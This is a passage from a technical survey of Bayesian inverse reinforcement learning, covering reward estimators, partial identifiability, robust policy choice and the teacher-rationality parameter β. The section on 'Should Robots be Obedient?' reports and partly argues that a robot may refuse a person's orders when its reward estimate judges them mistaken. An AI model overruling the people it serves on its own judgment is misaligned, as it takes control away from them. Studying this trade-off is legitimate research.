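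*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) tested all three estimators on Atari games. Its method, Bayesian REX, learns from rankings of 12 mediocre demonstrations. It trains a neural network to summarise the screen in 64 features, then freezes the network and samples only the 64 reward weights, with the Bradley-Terry model as the likelihood. Because this likelihood needs no Q-values, a laptop can draw 100,000 samples in about five minutes. For comparison, the paper used published scores of T-REX, which learns a maximum-likelihood reward from the same demonstrations.

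| Game | Best demonstration | Mean | Mode | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

No estimator was consistently best. The mean and mode had very similar scores in Breakout, and their gap in Beam Rider was small compared with the variation from one game to the next. The clearest difference was in Enduro, where the mode did far worse than the other two. T-REX's network was also trained differently, so its scores don't isolate the effect of the estimator. The mean was never the worst of the three, which is some reason to prefer it when its samples are reliable.

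### The mode depends on the units

The posterior mean minimises the expected squared error of the reward estimate, and the posterior median minimises the expected absolute error. *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators* (2016) shows that the mode is not always the best estimate when every error counts equally, however small, though textbooks often justify it on those grounds. Ramachandran and Amir note that posteriors over rewards typically have several peaks, so the highest one may not be representative.

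The mode also changes when the learner describes the same reward in different units. Suppose a teacher with β = 1 compares A and B ten times and picks A eight times. The MLE of the reward gap Δ is the value at which the model predicts 80%, which is ln 4, or 1.39. With a standard normal prior on the gap, the mode is where the slope of the log-posterior is zero:

8 − 10P − Δ = 0

P is the predicted probability of picking A. The solution is Δ ≈ 0.90, which corresponds to P = 71%.

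The mode changes if the learner keeps the same prior and data but describes the preference by P instead of Δ. Equal steps in P are not equal steps in Δ, so the density has to be divided by P(1 − P), which moves its peak. The peak now solves 7 − 8P − Δ = 0, which gives P = 74%, or a gap of 1.06. The learner's "most probable" reward has changed even though its beliefs are the same. *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (2021) gives a similar example with a coin, and *Relative belief inferences from decision theory* (2024) lists this dependence on the choice of variable as a well-known defect of the mode.

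The MLE does not have this problem, since 80% and a gap of 1.39 are the same estimate. The mean does depend on the units, because averaging P gives a different result from averaging the gap and then converting it to P. By the mean-reward theorem, the learner should average rewards rather than P, because policy values are linear in the reward.

### When the estimators agree

With more data, the three estimates of the gap come together:

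| Times the teacher picked A | MLE | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 1.39 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 80 of 100 | 1.39 | 1.31 | 1.32 |
| 800 of 1,000 | 1.39 | 1.38 | 1.38 |

Each comparison adds a term to the log-likelihood, while the log-prior stays the same size. The prior's effect on the estimate therefore shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. The standard error shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n. After ten comparisons, the mode is 0.49 below the MLE and the standard error is 0.79. After 1,000, the difference is about 0.01 and the standard error is 0.08, so the choice of estimator hardly matters compared with the noise in the data.

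This agreement requires three conditions. The prior must give some probability to rewards near the one that best fits the data. The number of unknown weights must stay fixed or grow much more slowly than the amount of data. And one reward must fit the data better than all others, because the prior still determines the choice between rewards that fit equally well. The estimators can agree even if the model of the teacher is wrong, but they will then generally agree on the wrong reward.

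Different reward estimates can lead to the same policy well before the estimates themselves agree. After a single observation, all three of the driver's estimates led the car to take a one-minute detour. In tests by Bajgar and colleagues, the Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods all performed as well as the teacher after 15 demonstrations of landing a spacecraft, or three of highway driving.

### Guarding against the worst rewards

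The policy with the lowest expected loss may do very badly under some plausible rewards. If roadworks lengthen the driver's detour to four minutes, turning left counts as 5, 7 or 11 minutes for her, depending on how much she dislikes it, and averages 8. Going round always counts as 9. Turning left is better under the mean reward, but a cautious learner might go round, accepting an extra minute on average to rule out the 11-minute case.

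Two common measures of this risk come from finance. Value at risk (VaR) is the return that a policy exceeds under, say, 95% of the posterior. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return in the remaining 5% of cases. CVaR accounts for how bad those cases are, and it is much easier to optimise.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine caution with average performance. Their method, BROIL, looks for the policy that maximises

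λ × expected return + (1 − λ) × CVaR

With λ = 1 the learner optimises the mean reward, and with λ = 0 it considers only the worst cases. If CVaR covers the worst tenth of cases, the learner in the roadworks example goes round the block when λ is below about two thirds. For problems small enough to list every state, BROIL finds the best policy by linear programming. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends BROIL to continuous states and actions.

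In one test of BROIL, a factory had to decide when to replace machine parts. Doing nothing was cheap on average but had a small chance of being very expensive, especially for old machines. The policy optimized for the mean reward never replaced anything. The most cautious policy always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in middle-aged ones. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved the worst cases with only a small loss in average return.

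The choice also depends on whether the learner guards against low returns or against large losses relative to some alternative. In the roadworks example, a learner that judges each route by its worst tenth of returns goes round, because turning left might count as 11 minutes. A learner that guards against value loss turns left, because that can lose at most two minutes compared with her best option, while going round could lose four if she doesn't mind left turns.

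BROIL's second test showed a similar difference. A teacher crossed a grid on white cells and avoided red ones, but this didn't show how bad red was. From a new starting point, the policy for the mean reward took the quickest way out, through red cells. The version that guarded against doing worse than the teacher avoided red completely when λ was small. The version that guarded against low returns still crossed one red cell, because white cells might also carry a penalty and a longer route would cross more of them.

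A learner can also use the posterior to check a policy obtained another way. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sample reward functions from the posterior, compute the policy's value loss under each, and take a high percentile of the losses as a bound, with a margin for sampling error. From one demonstration of safe driving, their method correctly ranked a careful driver above one that ignored other cars, and both above one that tried to hit them. A worst-case bound based only on feature counts ranked the careful driver last, because that driver kept to the right-hand lane more than the teacher did.

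The reliability of these checks depends on the accuracy of the posterior. When 20% of the demonstrator's actions were random but the learner assumed the demonstrator was very reliable, the bound was often too low. Acting cautiously also reduces average performance when the posterior is right, and it depends on extreme cases, which approximate methods such as QVIRL estimate least well.

In the Bayesian REX experiments, the fifth percentile of predicted return identified a bad policy that the mean favoured in one game, but ranked a bad policy above a good one in another. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing survived for almost 100,000 steps and scored zero, but its average predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for a policy that played reasonably well. The fifth percentile ranked them correctly, at −1,557 for doing nothing and 31.5 for playing. In Breakout, however, the fifth percentile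 was −370 for the policy trained on the posterior mode, which scored 401, and 1.0 for a policy that never released the ball and scored zero. None of the demonstrations had scored above 32, so the learner had no evidence about much higher-scoring play. After the researchers added one game by each policy to the rankings, the fifth percentile rose to 289 for the good policy and fell to −13.5 for the one that never released the ball.

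## What the data cannot determine

The estimators agree in the long run only if one reward fits the data better than all the others, which almost never happens in IRL. Even with unlimited demonstrations, a set of rewards predicts exactly the same choices. Statisticians call this set the identified set and say that the reward is only partially identified.

### What a perfect teacher reveals

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes every reward for which a given policy is optimal. Suppose that rewards depend only on the state. The teacher's policy π is then optimal exactly when, for every state s and every action a,

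E[V(s′) | s, π(s)] ≥ E[V(s′) | s, a]

where V is the value of following π. No other action may lead, on average, to better states. A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition, because every state then has the same value and the two sides are equal. So does any other constant reward.

If rewards can also depend on the action, the learner can explain any policy by giving a reward of one to each action the teacher takes and zero to the rest. Our driver might go round the block because she dislikes left turns, or because she likes going round the block. Among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell chose the one that separates the teacher's policy most clearly from the alternatives, which is a reasonable convention but isn't supported by the data.

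### What a noisy teacher reveals

A teacher who chooses by soft Q-values narrows the set much further. Rearranging the formula for her choice probabilities gives

R(s, a) = (1/β) log P(a | s) + V_soft(s) − γ E[V_soft(s′)]

With unlimited data, the learner knows the first term on the right, but it never observes V_soft. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that V_soft can take any value in each state, and the formula will still give a reward under which the teacher behaves exactly as observed.

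To prove that the numbers picked are the soft values of the resulting reward, let g(s) be the soft value of state s minus the number picked for it. In the state where g is smallest, the soft Bellman equation implies that g is at least γ times an average of g over possible next states, so the minimum of g is at least γ times itself. Since γ is below one, the minimum can't be negative. By the same argument, the maximum can't be positive, so g is zero everywhere.

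Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state add up to one, so the data supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n degrees of freedom in the rewards.

Any two rewards in the set therefore differ by c(s) − γ E[c(s′)] for some function c of the state. Adding such a term is called potential shaping. It rewards the teacher for leaving some states and penalizes her for entering them. In economics, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) derived an earlier version of this result in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showing exactly how far behaviour falls short of determining the rewards in their models. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where the learner also cannot learn anything about situations the teacher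 never reaches.

### A taxi driver with two sets of motives

A taxi driver waits for passengers at the station or the airport. Each hour she either stays where she is or drives to the other place. The learner knows that β is 1 and γ is 0.9, and has watched her for so long that it knows her choice probabilities exactly. Here are two of the rewards that fit:

| Choice | Probability | Reward A | Reward B |
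|---|---|---|---|
| Station: stay | 25% | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| Station: drive to the airport | 75% | −0.29 | −9.29 |
| Airport: stay | 75% | −0.29 | 0.71 |
| Airport: drive to the station | 25% | −1.39 | 8.61 |

V_soft is zero in both places under reward A, so reward A is the logarithm of the probabilities. Under reward B, V_soft is 10 at the airport and 0 at the station.

The two rewards imply very different preferences. Under B, the driver gets a large reward for leaving the airport but usually stays because returning carries an even larger penalty. Under both rewards, leaving and returning is worth 1.1 less than staying for the same two hours, and that difference is all we can infer from her three-to-one odds of staying.

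As long as the learner drives the same taxi with the same discount factor, it doesn't matter which reward it has. Skalse and Abate prove that all the rewards in such a set rank every policy in the same order. But if the learner takes over at the airport for the last hour of a shift, and nothing after that hour counts, it stays there under reward A and leaves under reward B.

### Why mistakes help

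A teacher who sometimes errs can reveal more about her reward than one who never does. Suppose our commuter always went round the block when this added one minute. The learner could conclude only that she would give up at least a minute to avoid a left turn. It could not determine whether she would still prefer the detour if roadworks made it four minutes long. In fact, she slips and takes the left turn on one evening in four. If β is known, the learner can infer from this rate that she would give up two minutes to avoid the turn, because the rate depends on how close the two routes are in value to her.

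The same holds for comparisons. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the options, while Boltzmann-noisy ones also reveal the size of the gaps between them. Skalse and colleagues warn that recovering the gaps depends on the precise form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times.

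The extra information comes as much from the model as from the data. If the commuter's left turns were lapses that happened one evening in four regardless of the stakes, the learner would still conclude that she would give up exactly two minutes, when she might actually give up thirty. If comparison labels flipped at a fixed rate, even unlimited data would give only the order of the options. The learner also needs to know β, because choices determine only β times the reward gap.

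### What each kind of data leaves open

The table shows Skalse and colleagues' results for unlimited data from one environment, with β known. The last column is about finding the best policy in that same environment.

| Data | What stays undetermined | Enough for the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| Boltzmann choices, by optimal or soft Q-values | Shaping, and how an action's reward is split among its possible outcomes | Yes |
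| Noisy comparisons of whole paths | Shaping that is equal at every starting state, and rewards that no path can reach | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of any two fragments of paths | Only rewards for impossible events | Yes |
| Error-free choices between gambles over whole paths | As for noisy comparisons of whole paths, plus the overall scale | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of whole paths | At least as much as with gambles, and sometimes more | Not always |

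The last row does not hold when outcomes are random. A commuter may rank arriving on time above arriving five minutes late, and arriving five minutes late above arriving an hour late. The learner cannot tell from this ranking whether she would accept a guaranteed five-minute delay to avoid a one-in-ten chance of arriving an hour late.

Comparisons of fragments do so well because shaping cancels only over complete paths. Over a complete path, the rewards that shaping adds for leaving and entering states offset one another, except for a term that depends on where the path starts. They do not offset one another in this way over a one-hour clip. If the taxi driver compared an hour of waiting at the airport with an hour of driving away from it, she would prefer waiting under reward A and driving away under reward B. But the comparison distinguishes the two rewards only if she judges the hour by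 itself and ignores where it leaves her, which is hard for a professional driver.

Observing optimal behaviour is enough to find the best policy but, outside trivial environments, not to rank the others. Skalse and Abate expect that two rewards with the same best policies can rank the other policies very differently. This matters when a learner can't find the best policy and has to settle for a good one.

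Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two data sources leaves less ambiguity about the reward than either alone, provided that each rules out some reward functions the other allows. However, most sources from the same environment leave similar ambiguities.

### When the environment changes

The second row of the table concerns how a reward is split among outcomes. Suppose one left turn in ten ends in a near miss, and the commuter's choices imply that, on average, she dislikes a left turn as much as a two-minute delay. She might dislike every left turn that much, or she might dislike only the near misses, each as much as a twenty-minute delay. No number of evenings at this junction would distinguish the two rewards, because her choice depends only on the average. If new traffic lights then reduce near misses to one left turn in a hundred, a car using the first reward will still go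 round the block, while a car using the second will turn left.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, then for any average reward you choose, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that average in the new environment. Skalse and Abate add that even a tiny change in the probabilities or the discount factor is enough to allow the largest error possible on their scale.

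The theorems describe worst cases, though, and small changes in probability have large effects only when rewards are extreme. For example, raising the chance of a near miss from 10% to 11% makes a left turn as bad on average as losing seven minutes, rather than two, only if the commuter enjoys each safe turn as much as saving 48 minutes and dislikes each near miss as much as losing 452. Small changes can do much less harm to a learner that rules out such extreme rewards in advance. The result on outcome probabilities also requires rewards that depend on the next state.

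Comparisons of whole paths are better evidence here. A commuter who compares a drive that had a near miss with one that didn't shows directly how much the near miss matters to her. For events that can occur, the only ambiguity left is shaping. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment with the same discount factor. So in theory, a reward learned from noisy path comparisons can still be used when the dynamics change, as long as nothing happens that was impossible before.

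### What the estimators do with the identified set

Every reward in the set has the same likelihood, so maximum likelihood gives no reason to prefer one. A program still has to return something. Suppose the learner searches for the taxi driver's four rewards by following the gradient of the log-likelihood. The likelihood is flat in the directions of shaping, so the search never moves in those directions and ends at the best-fitting reward closest to where it began. If it begins with all rewards at zero, it ends here:

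| Choice | Estimated reward |
|---|---|
| Station: stay | −0.58 |
| Station: drive to the airport | 0.03 |
| Airport: stay | 0.58 |
| Airport: drive to the station | −0.03 |

This is only the reward in the set with the smallest sum of squares, even though it looks like a sensible discovery that she likes being at the airport and doesn't mind driving. A search that began at reward B would have stayed at B.

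Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most existing methods return an arbitrary member of the set of rewards consistent with the data, act on it as if it were the true reward, and don't estimate how much error this might cause.

With unlimited data, a Bayesian learner's posterior is its prior restricted to the identified set. If the prior is Gaussian and centred on zero, with the same standard deviation for each of the four rewards, the posterior mean and mode are both the reward in the table above, whatever the standard deviation. Penalised maximum likelihood gives the same reward. A learner using any of these estimates would stay at the airport for the last hour of the shift.

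Their agreement is no evidence that this is right. The full posterior gives the probability that leaving would be better:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Probability that leaving is better |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 3 | 38% |
| 10 | 46% |

Another thousand hours of watching would not change these figures. The posterior shows the uncertainty, which no single estimate does, but the amount of uncertainty comes from the prior. A learner whose prior was centred on good fares from the airport could conclude that it should leave.

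### Credible sets that are too small

Suppose a commuter who never errs always goes round the block to avoid a left turn when the detour adds one minute, and always turns left when it would add six. The longest detour she would accept is somewhere between one and six minutes, and watching her repeat these two choices cannot narrow that range. A learner whose prior is exponential with a mean of two minutes will settle on a 95% credible set from 1 to 5.1 minutes. If her true limit is 5.5 minutes, the set will exclude it however long the learner watches.

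Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, show that in large samples the Bayesian set of most probable values typically leaves out part of the estimated identified set, whereas confidence sets extend beyond its edges. Confidence sets are wider because they must maintain their coverage wherever the true value lies in the identified set and allow for sampling error in the set's edges.

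The credible set is still calibrated over commuters drawn from the prior, but part of its narrowness comes from the prior and can be mistaken for something learned from the data. Moon and Schorfheide recommend reporting the credible set together with an estimate of the identified set and information about the prior within it. The same warning applies to methods that guard against the worst 5% of the posterior, since the prior may determine which rewards are in that 5%.

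Lazzati and Metelli do not use a prior. Their learner considers every reward in the identified set and picks the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. If the detour takes this commuter three minutes, turning left could lose three minutes, if she would have given up six to avoid the turn, and going round could lose two, if she would have given up only one. The learner therefore goes round, whereas a learner using the posterior mean of about 2.5 minutes turns left.

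The method also reports the largest loss its choice could cause, here two minutes, so the user can decide whether that is acceptable. If it is not, the only options are to collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee. The worst-case loss also has to be finite. For the taxi driver's last hour, shaping can make either choice look arbitrarily bad, so the rule can't decide between them unless someone first sets limits on the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, which partly takes the place of a prior.

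### Fixing a reward in advance

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every state, which supplies the n missing numbers. Kang traces this approach to Magnac and Thesmar. Van der Laan and colleagues generalize the assumption by fixing each state's average reward under some reference policy.

An anchor is reliable only if the learner has good reason to believe the assumption behind it. If the learner assumes that the taxi driver gets a reward of 0 for staying in either place, her choices imply a reward of 11 for driving to the airport and −11 for driving back. If it assumes instead that either drive has a reward of −1, her choices imply a reward of −1.58 for staying at the station and −0.42 for staying at the airport. Both sets of rewards fit her choices perfectly, but they can lead the learner to act differently when conditions change.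 Suppose the learner is at the station for the last hour, and a new toll on the airport road reduces the driver's reward by 5. With the first anchor, the learner pays the toll and drives to the airport, and with the second it stays at the station.

A deadline can also make the reward identifiable, with fewer assumptions. Cao and colleagues show that the teacher's behaviour can determine the reward function up to a constant if that function is the same at every step and the learner knows what the end is worth to her. She must also be able to reach every state in the same number of steps, and her possible routes must be varied enough. For the taxi driver, two-hour shifts that begin at the station would be enough. Her choices in the second hour reveal the immediate rewards, because nothing comes later. Comparing them with her choices in the first hour then shows how much she cares where she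 spends the second.

### Watching in several environments

Because of shaping, a teacher's choices don't separate the reward she gets now from the reward she expects later. A second environment, or a second teacher with the same reward and a different discount factor, can separate the two. Cao and colleagues prove that two teachers are enough to determine the reward up to a constant if their environments or discount factors differ in the right way. Each teacher's choices give a formula for the reward that contains her unknown state values. Setting the two formulas equal gives one linear equation for every state and action, with two unknowns for every state, so there are usually enough equations when actions have varied effects. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for determining the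 reward up to a constant.

How well this works in practice depends on how different the two settings are. Suppose a second taxi driver has the same reward as the first but is less patient. The table shows how often she would stay at the airport:

| Her discount factor | Under reward A | Under reward B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.89 | 75% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 5% |

A few hours of watching would rule out one of the two rewards with a discount factor of 0.5, but with 0.89 it would take a couple of thousand observed choices. Cao and colleagues point out more generally that when the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities become large errors in the reward. For the same reason, a small change of environment does little harm to a learner that has chosen the wrong one of these two rewards, and the environments where that mistake would do the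 most harm are also the most informative ones to watch.

The learner might therefore choose where to watch. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that can pick from a fixed list of environments, such as a robotics lab where changing the weight of an object is cheap but an hour of a skilled operator's time is not. The learner does the following:

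1. Ask for demonstrations in each environment in turn until the reward estimate is roughly right.
2. For each environment, measure how strongly the teacher's behaviour there would respond to a small change in the reward, in every possible direction. An environment reveals nothing about directions in which behaviour would not respond, such as shaping.
3. Compare this with the information already collected, and find the direction in which the environment would add most relative to what the learner has.
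4. Ask for the next demonstrations in the environment where this ratio is highest, update the estimate, and return to step 2.

The ratio in step 3 also bounds how badly the current estimate could perform in that environment, so the learner always chooses the environment where this guarantee is weakest. The first step is necessary because the ratio depends on the unknown reward. When outcomes are random, chance can also shift the estimate in directions that an environment provides no information about, and the method removes this drift.

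Villin and colleagues prove that after n rounds the largest loss across the listed environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, and that this rate does not depend on the length of the list. In an environment not on the list, some loss may never disappear, because what matters there may be impossible to learn from the listed ones. In their experiments, the method learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives, which included an earlier method that designs new environments for the teacher.

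These guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the teacher chooses by soft Q-values with a known β. If the learner has β wrong, the results still hold, but with an added error that grows as the teacher departs further from the assumed model. The method also requires the teacher's reward to stay the same across environments. This is easy to arrange in a simulator, but a real person's reward may change with conditions, as when a commuter feels differently about left turns in the rain.

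## How reliable the teacher is assumed to be

Villin and colleagues assume that the learner knows β, as do most of the methods described so far. With a real person, the learner has to guess or estimate β. A wrong guess can be harmless or disastrous, depending on the estimator and on what else the learner takes as fixed.

### What a wrong beta does to each estimator

In the Boltzmann formula for a single choice, β and the reward appear only as a product. A maximum-likelihood learner that assumes the wrong β therefore still estimates this product correctly. Dividing it by the wrong β scales the reward estimate by a positive constant, which doesn't change the learner's preferred action.

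Suppose our driver turns left on 25% of evenings when the detour adds one minute, and on 90% when it adds four. These figures imply that β times the cost of a minute is 1.1, and that β times the cost of a left turn is 2.2. The learner's assumption about β then affects only the units:

| Assumed β | Cost of a minute | Cost of a left turn | Minutes she would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
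| 1.1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

The same is true of sequences of choices, whether the teacher uses optimal or soft Q-values, because both double when every reward doubles and β halves. But some papers define soft values differently. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, give the entropy bonus a weight of one whatever β is, so the scaling fails in tasks with several steps. In the earlier example of three equally good routes, two of which go through town, the driver goes through town two times out of three at every β under the usual soft formula. With the fixed bonus, she does so two times out of three if β is 1 and eight times out of nine if β is 3.

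A posterior generally does change with β, because β determines how much each observation counts against the prior. In the driver's first example, the learner thought that she would give up 0, 2 or 6 minutes to avoid a left turn, with a prior mean of 1.8, and saw her go round the block once. If the detour now takes 2.5 minutes, its assumption about β can decide which way the car goes:

| Assumed β | Posterior mean | Action |
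|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 minutes | Turn left |
| 1.1 | 3.0 minutes | Go round |
| 5 | 3.6 minutes | Go round |

The MLE is 6 minutes in all three rows. A Bayesian learner can get the same protection by putting its prior on β times the reward, as the penalty on βΔ did earlier. But then it can't use prior knowledge about the size of the reward itself.

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) modelled people predicting each other's choices as Bayesian learners, each with a fitted assumption about how random the other person is. A learner who assumes less randomness learns more from each choice. Each series of games was too short to separate this assumption from randomness in the learner's own predictions.

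### When the scale is not free

The MLE is no longer protected against a wrong β when the learner fixes the size of some reward in advance. Suppose the learner sets the penalty for each minute at 1 and sees only choices between a left turn and a one-minute detour, and the driver turns left on one evening in four. The learner then estimates that the driver would give up 3 minutes to avoid a left turn if it assumes β is 0.55, 2 minutes if β is 1.1, and 1.5 minutes if β is 2.2. The estimate falls as β rises because a reliable driver who still errs that often must find the two routes almost equally good. A limit on the size of the weights can have a similar effect. If the assumed β is too low, the best-fitting weights may lie outside the limit, and the best ones inside it can have different proportions.

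The learner can also infer β from a reward of known size if the choices vary enough. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), people compare allocations that include payments. The payment's effect on the choice depends only on its size and β, so in principle the learner can find β by varying the payment. The paper's method, however, estimates only the product of β and each person's costs.

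With several teachers, scaling all their βs by the same factor is still harmless, but the ratios between them matter. Suppose one careful teacher prefers A to B in 7 comparisons out of 10, and three careless teachers together prefer B in 18 out of 30. A learner that assumes the same β for everyone concludes that B is better, because B is preferred in 21 of the 40 comparisons. If it assumes that the careful teacher's β is more than 1.5 times that of the others, it concludes that A is better. The ratios also matter when one teacher gives several kinds of feedback, since she may compare drives more reliably than she demonstrates them.

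Some recent methods give each feature its own β to represent how much attention the teacher pays to it, which makes it harder to tell indifference from inattention. If a driver's choices never respond to road noise, she may not care about it or may not have noticed it, and the likelihood is the same in both cases. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) addresses this by having the robot request a second set of demonstrations in which the person attends to particular features. The robot then assumes a high β for those features and a low β for the rest. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) does the same for comparisons, with a new set of βs for each question. Both methods assume that people attend to the features the robot expects them to.

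### A robot that may overrule orders

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied what these differences mean for a robot that takes orders. In each round, a person orders the robot to take one of several actions, and the robot decides whether to obey. Both want the same thing, but only the person knows the reward, which is a weighted sum of known features. She chooses her orders by the Boltzmann formula, so some are mistakes. Each round is independent of the last, so the robot has no need to plan ahead. (In the paper, β is a temperature, so a larger β there means more mistakes.)

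A robot's obedience is the probability that it follows an order. Its autonomy advantage is the extra reward it expects to earn compared with a robot that always obeys. Following an order adds nothing to this advantage, so a robot can gain one only by sometimes disobeying.

Their first theorem is that the optimal robot acts on the posterior mean. The proof uses the same linearity argument as Ramachandran and Amir's mean-reward theorem. In expectation, this robot does at least as well as one that obeys every order, and it obeys every order itself only if the person never errs. A second theorem covers any robot whose estimate converges to the true reward, whether it uses the mean, the mode or the MLE. Such a robot eventually gains the largest possible advantage over blind obedience and obeys only when the order is the best action.

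The estimators differ most at the first order. After a single order the unrestricted MLE does not exist, as with one-sided comparisons, so the robot needs a limit on the size of the weights. If the limit is generous enough, the robot follows every first order that some set of weights would make the best action:

1. Take weights under which the order is best, and scale them up until its predicted probability exceeds one half.
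2. The MLE makes the order at least as probable as these weights do, so its predicted probability also exceeds one half.
3. No other action can then be as probable. In the Boltzmann model the most probable action is the one with the highest reward, so the robot obeys.

A robot that uses the posterior mean or mode may refuse the same order. Suppose a self-driving car starts with probabilities of 5%, 60% and 35% that its passenger would give up 0, 2 or 6 minutes to avoid a left turn. The detour takes one minute, and her first order is to turn left. With β at 1.1, this order raises the probability of 0 minutes only to 20%. The posterior mode is 2 minutes and the mean is 1.6, so a car that uses either one takes the detour. The MLE is 0, so a car that uses it turns left.

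Milli and colleagues count this early obedience as an advantage of the MLE. But if the car's prior and noise model are right, refusing is the better choice because it has an 80% chance of being what she wants. Early obedience is an advantage only if the model may be wrong, or if people value obedience for its own sake.

They also prove that a wrong β never changes what the MLE robot does but can change what the optimal robot does. They suggest that this may help explain why maximum-entropy IRL, which fixes β at one, works well in practice. The proof assumes the weights can be any size, whereas the theorem about first orders needs a limit on their size. With a limit, the MLE robot's actions are certain to stay the same only when the best-fitting weights lie inside it under both the correct β and the wrong one.

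The simulations had ten actions and ten features, with weights and features drawn from standard normal distributions. The person's temperature was 2, which is a β of 0.5 here. The maximum-likelihood robot earned more reward than an obedient one, and it obeyed less as it learned. With a less reliable person, its advantage over the obedient robot grew more slowly but ended up larger.

The researchers then gave the robot the wrong number of features. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it should have, but still reached the full advantage eventually. A robot with missing features obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. For example, a car whose features leave out schools can treat a passenger's sensible order to avoid a street with a school as an error.

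The theorem about first orders also provides a test for missing features. With ten features, each of ten random actions is best under some weights, so the MLE robot should agree with any first order. With too few features, some actions are not best under any weights, so the robot would disagree with an order to take one of them. To run the test, the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether an estimate from each order alone agrees with that order. If the estimates often disagree, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the plain MLE robot when features were missing, and equally well when none were. The test would not work with the posterior mean, which may not agree with a first order even when no features are missing.

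### Measuring beta with a known reward

The simplest way to separate β from the reward is to give the person a known reward to pursue and count the mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues did this for demonstrations, comparisons and stops in a ten-by-ten grid world with tiles of four colours. Simulated people gave feedback five times for each of four known rewards, and the learner chose the β that made this feedback most probable. It then used that β to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback, and acted on the posterior mean. The reward weights always had length one, so their scale could not compensate for a wrong β.

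When the simulated people were very noisy, the learner with the fitted β lost much less reward than one that assumed β = 1, and did about as well as one that knew the true value. Overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it.

A single mistake by the teacher can mislead the learner more if the learner overestimates β than if it underestimates it. Suppose the teacher picks an option that is worse by 3 units. If β is 1, this choice has a probability of about 1 in 21 under the true reward. A learner that assumes a β of 5 calculates a probability of about 1 in 3 million, so it will prefer almost any reward under which the choice was right. A learner that assumes a β of 0.2 calculates about 1 in 3, so it moves only slightly away from the true reward, and later choices can correct it.

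The paper also offers a proof that a low β is harmless when the teacher never errs, because the true reward is then an MLE at any β. The proof leaves out the total weight in the Boltzmann formula, and the driver's table is a counterexample. If she would give up two minutes, going round the block is the right choice, but a reward of six minutes makes that choice more probable, so the true reward is not the MLE. The experiments are therefore better evidence than this proof for guessing a low β.

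Fitting β also helped with some systematic errors. For simulated people who were short-sighted and paid too much attention to extreme rewards, it cut the normalised loss from 0.37 to 0.11, compared with 0.05 for a learner that knew the exact biases. It did not help with people who were too optimistic.

The value of β also affects which type of feedback the learner should request. Demonstrations were the most informative feedback when teachers were reliable, but comparisons were the most informative when teachers were unreliable. An unreliable demonstrator has many uninformative actions to choose from, whereas the learner can pick two informative options for a comparison. Using the right β values to choose the questions was particularly important in one test where the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons.

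In a user study, seven people each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five rewards, using controls that slipped during the demonstrations. The researchers fitted β on four of the rewards and tested it on the fifth. Fitting β improved the results for demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was largest when the learner chose which kind of feedback to request. The method requires people to pursue an assigned goal as they would their own, which is easier in a game than in daily life.

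### Teachers of unequal skill

A learner with many teachers can estimate their βs without knowing the rewards, because a teacher who often disagrees with the others is probably less reliable. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) does this for comparisons by paid online workers. Its algorithm alternates between estimating each worker's β from the current rewards and estimating the rewards from the current βs. To fix the scale, it normalizes the rewards to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

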